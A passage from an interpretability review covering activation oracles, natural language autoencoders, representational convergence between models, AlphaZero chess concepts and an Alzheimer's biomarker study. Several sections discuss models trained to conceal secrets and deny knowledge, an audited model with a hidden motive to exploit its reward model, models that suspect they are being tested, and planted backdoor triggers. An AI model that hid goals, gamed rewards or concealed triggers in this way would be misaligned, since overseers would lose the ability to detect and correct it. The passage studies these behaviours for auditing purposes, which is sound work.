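Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: answering questions about instructions given to the model, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The classifications include judging whether a statement is true, with labels that people can check, so the human simulator problem applies to oracles as well.

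An oracle trained to predict nearby words also learns a shortcut called *text inversion*. It can reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, as any language model could if shown the text. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) that text inversion explains many apparent successes. The oracles they tested often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when pressed to be specific.

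Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train the oracle not to use the shortcut. They had another model split a piece of written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the words of the first half. This and three other changes raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They describe the gain in capability as marginal, though the answers were less vague and contained fewer made-up details.

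Oracles can sometimes do more than reconstruct text. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.1 out of 5 using activations from the last 50 tokens, higher than the model itself, which was given the full text. With activations from only the last token, the oracle scored 1.3.

### Tests with a known secret

The clearest way to test a method for reading what a model knows is to give the model a known piece of information and check whether the method finds it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another answers as if the user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The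 third follows encoded instructions in its prompt. A smaller language model then tries to guess the secret using various tools.

The best tools overall needed no access to activations. One begins the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. Another has the model write the user's next message, since its training to conceal the secret may apply only to its own replies. These methods worked more than 90% of the time for both the user's gender and the encoded instructions. Tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, also helped with both, but less.

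The secret word was much harder to find, and no method did well. Asking the model to reveal the word in another language helped, because training had mainly suppressed the English word. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the encoded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best questioning method on two of the three secrets, but not on the encoded instructions.

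Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on facts that models had learned in fine-tuning. They invented 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food, and trained models on 500 short texts about each person. For example, a model then read only "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name Maria's favourite food from the model's activations. Oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

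The open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so reading the activations recovered only a small part of what the models could answer. The oracles may not account for the whole gap, because the models did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no questions. That fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that some of what a model needs to answer a question is specific to the question's form. When a sentence only introduces a person, the activations may not represent that person's favourite food at all.

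These tests are also easier than real investigations in some ways. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave traces of that topic everywhere in a model's activations. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained models on the secret word and the user's gender without mixing in ordinary conversations, and the tools that read activations performed unrealistically well.

### When to believe an oracle

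An oracle that is right a fifth of the time could still be useful if people knew which fifth. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with four oracles and 20 possible secret words. They compared the answers that each oracle wrote freely with those it gave when they calculated its probability for every word on the list. They also asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100:

| Model studied | Right when writing freely | Right when choosing from the list | Chance that a right answer has a higher rating than a wrong one |
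|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% |

In the last column, 50% means the confidence rating carries no information about whether the oracle's answer is right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B rated its confidence at 100 almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher confidence ratings on average when it was wrong.

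The middle columns show that the oracles encoded more than they stated. Most of their wrong answers were words from outside the list, such as "secret" or "password". An oracle can therefore have a gap between what it encodes and what it states, which is the problem people hoped it would solve in another model. Giving it a list helps a great deal, but an investigator looking for an unknown secret doesn't have one.

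Repeated sampling is a better guide to whether an answer is right than the oracle's own rating. On the secret word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept an answer only if at least 80% of ten samples agreed on it, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but this meant discarding about four-fifths of the cases. Sampling therefore helps investigators decide which findings to follow up, but it leaves the discarded cases unresolved, and those might include the secret they need.

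An oracle can also learn to overlook something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the activations of a secret-keeping model made it worse at finding that model's secret, although they had expected it to become an expert on the model. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, oracles trained on models with other secrets 71%, and an oracle trained on a model with the same secret 35%. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model could still find "moon".

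The word was still in the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's activations could identify it far more often than chance. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 also restored much of its ability to name the word. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was constant across all the training activations and so never helped to tell one example from another. The study covers only five words and one model, but anyone who trains an oracle on the model they suspect runs the same risk.

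### Turning an activation into text and back

Nobody can write down the correct description of an activation for an oracle to learn from. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid the need for one by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns a vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs $z$. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the paragraphs and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the average of

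$$\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with more reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. After training, the reconstructions account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French makes the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the text doesn't seem to contain a hidden code.

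The method has led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message, and the descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-written poem and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change to the activations. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

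But the descriptions also contain many false statements. For one text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a royal chronicle that the text did not mention. The descriptions are more often right about broad themes than about specific details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often right than claims that appear once. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

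The training objective may explain why, since the reconstructor needs only words that lead it to roughly the right vector. The name of a Korean chronicle may do that as well as the phrase "Korean history". Consistent with this, deleting a false but related claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, though deleting a true claim harmed it most. Reading the text lets people check claims about it, but not claims about what the model is thinking.

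Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions indirectly when they studied whether Claude suspects that it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned a test more often when the researchers pushed the activations towards that idea, and generally less often when they made the test more realistic. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The method also misses cases. In one, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it.

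Anthropic reports that, in the audit of the model that exploited its reward model, auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Auditors without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. None of these auditors could search the model's training data. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the suspect model, so its own weights also stored information about the fictitious Oxford study. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since the information came from the suspect model either way, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the method can read a fact from activations alone.

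The choice of layer mattered too. Autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual habits but not the motive behind them. Researchers also can't read everything, because each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Only the knowledge in use

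Even a better reader could find only what the activations contain. A model does not need to retrieve the capital of France to process a cake recipe, so a perfect description of its activations during that task would not mention Paris. Cywiński and colleagues similarly found that a model asked directly for its secret word can refuse without retrieving it, and that the activations then often contain no sign of the word.

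Suppose a model has a neuron that fires only on a particular phrase:

$$s = \text{ReLU}(k \cdot x - \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that reaches the neuron, $k$ is the key for the phrase and $\theta$ is a threshold that only the phrase exceeds. On every other input, $s$ is exactly zero. A second model without the neuron would have different weights, but its other activations would be the same on every prompt that leaves out the phrase. No reader of activations, however accurate, could distinguish the two models using those prompts.

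Testing more prompts doesn't solve this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token phrases. Investigators can concentrate on likely phrases, but someone who plants a trigger can choose an unlikely one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put its own trigger into words, in which case a verbaliser might miss it even when the phrase appears.

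Ordinary facts are easier to bring out, because early layers add many facts about a person as soon as the model reads the name. Researchers could read the vector for each name on a long list, but they would miss anyone not on the list and any fact that the name alone doesn't bring up, as may have happened with the invented people's favourite foods. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that such facts are common even in leading models, which often need to reason before they can recall a fact they have encoded.

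Finding something in the activations is therefore much stronger evidence than finding nothing. If several samples from an oracle give the same correct private address after a developer tried to delete it, the deletion has failed. If the oracle gives no address, the developer may have deleted it, the prompt may not have brought it into the activations, or the oracle may have learned to overlook it. More prompts and a second oracle with different training would make the last two explanations less likely. To rule them out, the developer would have to show that the weights can no longer produce the address.

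## Whether a model's concepts are ones that people can understand

Tools for reading activations express their results in terms people already have. This works only if the model's concepts have human counterparts. Otherwise, someone could find exactly where a network stores a piece of knowledge, extract it perfectly and still have no idea what it means.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, that different minds converge on much the same concepts, predicts that people will usually be able to understand a network's concepts. The prediction could fail if training rewarded distinctions that people never needed, leaving the network with alien concepts. It could also fail if the concepts are too tangled to learn from, with pieces of one idea scattered across the network and mixed with pieces of others.

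### Comparing nearest neighbours

Most of the evidence for shared concepts comes from comparing networks with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known version of the claim that networks share concepts, proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns only from pictures and another only from text.

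They prove this for an idealised case. Some networks learn by predicting which things occur together. The best such network makes the similarity of two things $a$ and $b$ equal to

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of observing both close together and $c$ is a constant. If beaches and umbrellas turn up together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is $\log 4 + c$. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so both networks learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match up so neatly. Huh and colleagues ask how language could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

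To test real models, they used images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and calculated the share of neighbours in common:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|N_{\text{image}} \cap N_{\text{caption}}|}{10}$$

Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

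Later work suggests that much of the difference between vision and language models is real. The original test used only 1,024 image-caption pairs, so an image's nearest neighbours might not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs instead, and the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many pictures of cars, a vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make. Agreement between two vision models held up in the larger collection, as did agreement between images and text when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours rather than the nearest ten. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

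### Correcting for chance

Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities rather than just the nearest neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher on CKA for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. One reason is that vectors with many entries tend to score as somewhat similar even when they are unrelated. Another is that researchers usually report the highest score between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Models with more layers have more pairs that could match by chance, and two 32-layer models have 1,024.

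To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the entire calculation, and counted only agreement above the level found with shuffled captions. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they represent them.

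Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a real trend, because the best score among shuffled layers also rises as vectors become more varied. In one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, the trend kept its direction after the correction. It is still unclear whether models are converging in their overall arrangement, but the evidence that they share broad neighbourhoods is much firmer.

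Comparisons among language models give another reason to be careful with CKA. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA score between models was 0.875 in the earlier layers but 0.274 in the later ones, where the models turn the input into an answer. Except in mathematics, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, which is surprising if similarity comes from representing reality accurately. Models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, higher than the 0.612 for trained models. Since untrained models have no concepts, a high CKA score is weak evidence of shared concepts unless it is compared with a baseline.

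### Translating between models

If two models arrange texts in nearly the same way, researchers should be able to match their vectors without knowing which texts they came from. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. They gave their method, vec2vec, a million vectors from each of two models, with different texts for each model. A translator network learned to convert one model's vectors into vectors that a second network could not distinguish from the other model's. It also had to preserve the distances between texts and recover the original vector when a translation was reversed.

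They then translated the vectors of new texts and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one:

| Translation | Right without translating | Right after translating | Right on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that separately built models share a detailed structure, at least on text like the training text. Medical records were much harder for most pairs of models. The last row is unimpressive because Stella and GTE share a base model and their vectors matched from the start.

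Jha and colleagues treated one model as unknown, translated its vectors for a set of emails into the space of a model they could query, and recovered information such as an email's topic. Researchers who had learned to interpret one network might likewise be able to interpret others by translating their vectors into its space. But they would still need a first network that people can understand, and these models all learned from text with similar objectives.

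### Why agreement between models is not enough

The natural abstraction hypothesis also claims that networks learn concepts similar to people's, and comparing two networks doesn't test that claim. Two vision models could represent exactly the same photos as similar because both rely on a texture that no person notices.

Models can also agree because they learned from the same sources. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models group related concepts. Three reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different. This suggests that for most of the models, the agreement reflects which words appear together in the training text more than what the words mean. Huh and colleagues add that developers often want AI to think like people, so current models may be more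 like each other, and more like us, than they had to be. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

A better test compares networks with people directly. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models, which have only read about colours, arrange them much as people perceive them. Arranging colours by which ones occur together in photos gave a similar result. This is good evidence for one simple domain, but psychologists had already mapped how people perceive colour, and no such map exists for concepts like "corrigibility" or "what the user meant".

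### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea with several separate mechanisms, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent.

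Kumar and colleagues draw their evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a tiny network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, usually without a fixed goal. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw that skull in the usual way. The trained network's picture looks identical to the bred one.

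These networks are small enough that researchers can draw a picture of what each neuron responds to. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network has no symmetric parts until its final layer, and changing its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways. The researchers also combined neurons in other ways to look for a tidier structure, but did not find one.

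This proves that a network can behave perfectly and still be disorganised inside. It also shows that comparing networks by their final layers can mislead, because these two would look the same there. But the trained network was trained on only one picture, so nothing in its training rewarded treating symmetry as a general idea. The evolved network descended from many others whose pictures people had found interesting. A large language model's training is more varied than either, so reusing an idea is more useful there.

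The evidence from language models is thinner. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but every time said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese make 10 animals. They take this as a sign that the model uses separate mechanisms for the same sum. However, a single mechanism that animal words sometimes disrupt would produce the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues also say that such signs fade in larger models but that the separate mechanisms could remain, so only studying the models' internals can settle the question.

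That work has found both shared mechanisms and fragmented ones. Llama 3.1 8B uses one mechanism to add numbers and count days, the kind of reuse Kumar and colleagues consider ideal. Othello-GPT has separate neurons for particular squares, and OLMo-2 needs partly different components to give the same fact in different formats. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that when independent factors generate the training data, transformers represent each factor in its own subspace. They tend to do so at first even when the factors aren't independent. So training doesn't always entangle factors, although the real world seldom divides into them so neatly. How easily people can understand a concept probably depends on how often training required the network to use it in different settings.

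### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a network knows something that people don't, its concepts may be unfamiliar but still understandable. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong players lacked but could learn.

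AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred with worse lines that it had considered, and assumed that some concept explained the choice. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step $t$ of the better and worse lines, they looked for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{at every step } t$$

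The researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones AlphaZero had learned late in training.

They then filtered the results in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It had to improve more than it did after training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
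- **Is it new?** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's activations on its own games, and then from patterns in its activations on human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

The second filter measures only what occurs in games, so a plan that grandmasters understand but rarely choose would also count as new.

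Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

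The four players each attempted 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. Together they answered 13 of 52 correctly before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterward. All four improved, but they were compared only with their own earlier scores, so some of the gain could have come from easier puzzles or from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have helped to separate these explanations.

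The concepts the players learned were hard to put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats. This creates a weakness near the enemy king that makes a later queen sacrifice possible. Players already knew the provocation, but not how AlphaZero combined it with a slow, strategic sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards. The players could learn the concept from examples without anyone naming it.

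The players saw only AlphaZero's outputs, its moves and calculations, and never its activations. People had already learned from its games, noticing for instance that it tends to advance the pawns at the edges of the board. The study added a way to use the activations to group positions that illustrate the same idea. The student network learned more from grouped positions than from random ones, which suggests that the grouping helps learning, but there is no comparable result for people. Because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn, we can't infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could understand.

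### Fragment length in Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described work on Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades on human DNA and on *methylation*, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from short fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood outside cells. The biotechnology publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89% success rate.

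Goodfire wanted to know what an Alzheimer's classifier relied on. It could use probes to predict both the methylation and the length of a DNA fragment from the model's last layer, but that didn't show which one the classifier used. Nine features of a sparse autoencoder accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

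To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers built a simple statistical classifier. They started with 2,478 measurements of fragment length in different regions of the genome and kept the 11 that most consistently helped to identify patients in a group of 81 people. They then tried the classifier on 25 people from a separate study. The table gives the chance that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

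| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length alone did better than guessing, but with only 25 people, the intervals overlap so much that it may not be better than methylation. The classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's, which suggests it doesn't just detect brain disease in general. Goodfire warns that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and says tests on larger groups are under way.

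Researchers could have reached the same idea without examining the model's internals, by changing the lengths of the fragments they gave it and watching its predictions. They could even have done without the model, since cancer researchers already use fragment length and the final classifier is a standard statistical method. But someone would first have had to think of testing fragment length. Goodfire fairly describes the benefit as choosing which hypotheses to test first. To measure that benefit, researchers could check whether leads from a model's internals hold up in new patients more often than leads that specialists choose without them.

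This case was also easier than AlphaZero in one respect, because biologists already had the concept of fragment length. Studying the model revealed a possible new use for it. If the nine features had not matched anything previously measured, the same tools would have produced nine unnamed directions.

### From narrow models to general ones

AlphaZero never saw a human game, and Pleiades learned from DNA rather than from human writing. If any models have concepts alien to people, narrow models like these are likely to, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that do many different tasks. It is therefore encouraging that people could learn something from both models. A language model trained on human writing should share more concepts with us.

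But interpretations are much easier to check in narrow models. Chess players can play a position out, and doctors can compare a prediction with a diagnosis. Each system also had one clear job, so researchers could ask which internal features mattered for it. A general model has many uses, and many of the concepts that matter most, such as a person's welfare, have no score to check against. If researchers found a direction in a language model that seemed to represent welfare, they could teach it to people by example, as with the chess puzzles. If people then disagreed with the model, researchers would have to decide whether the model had captured something about welfare that people had missed, or had a different concept.
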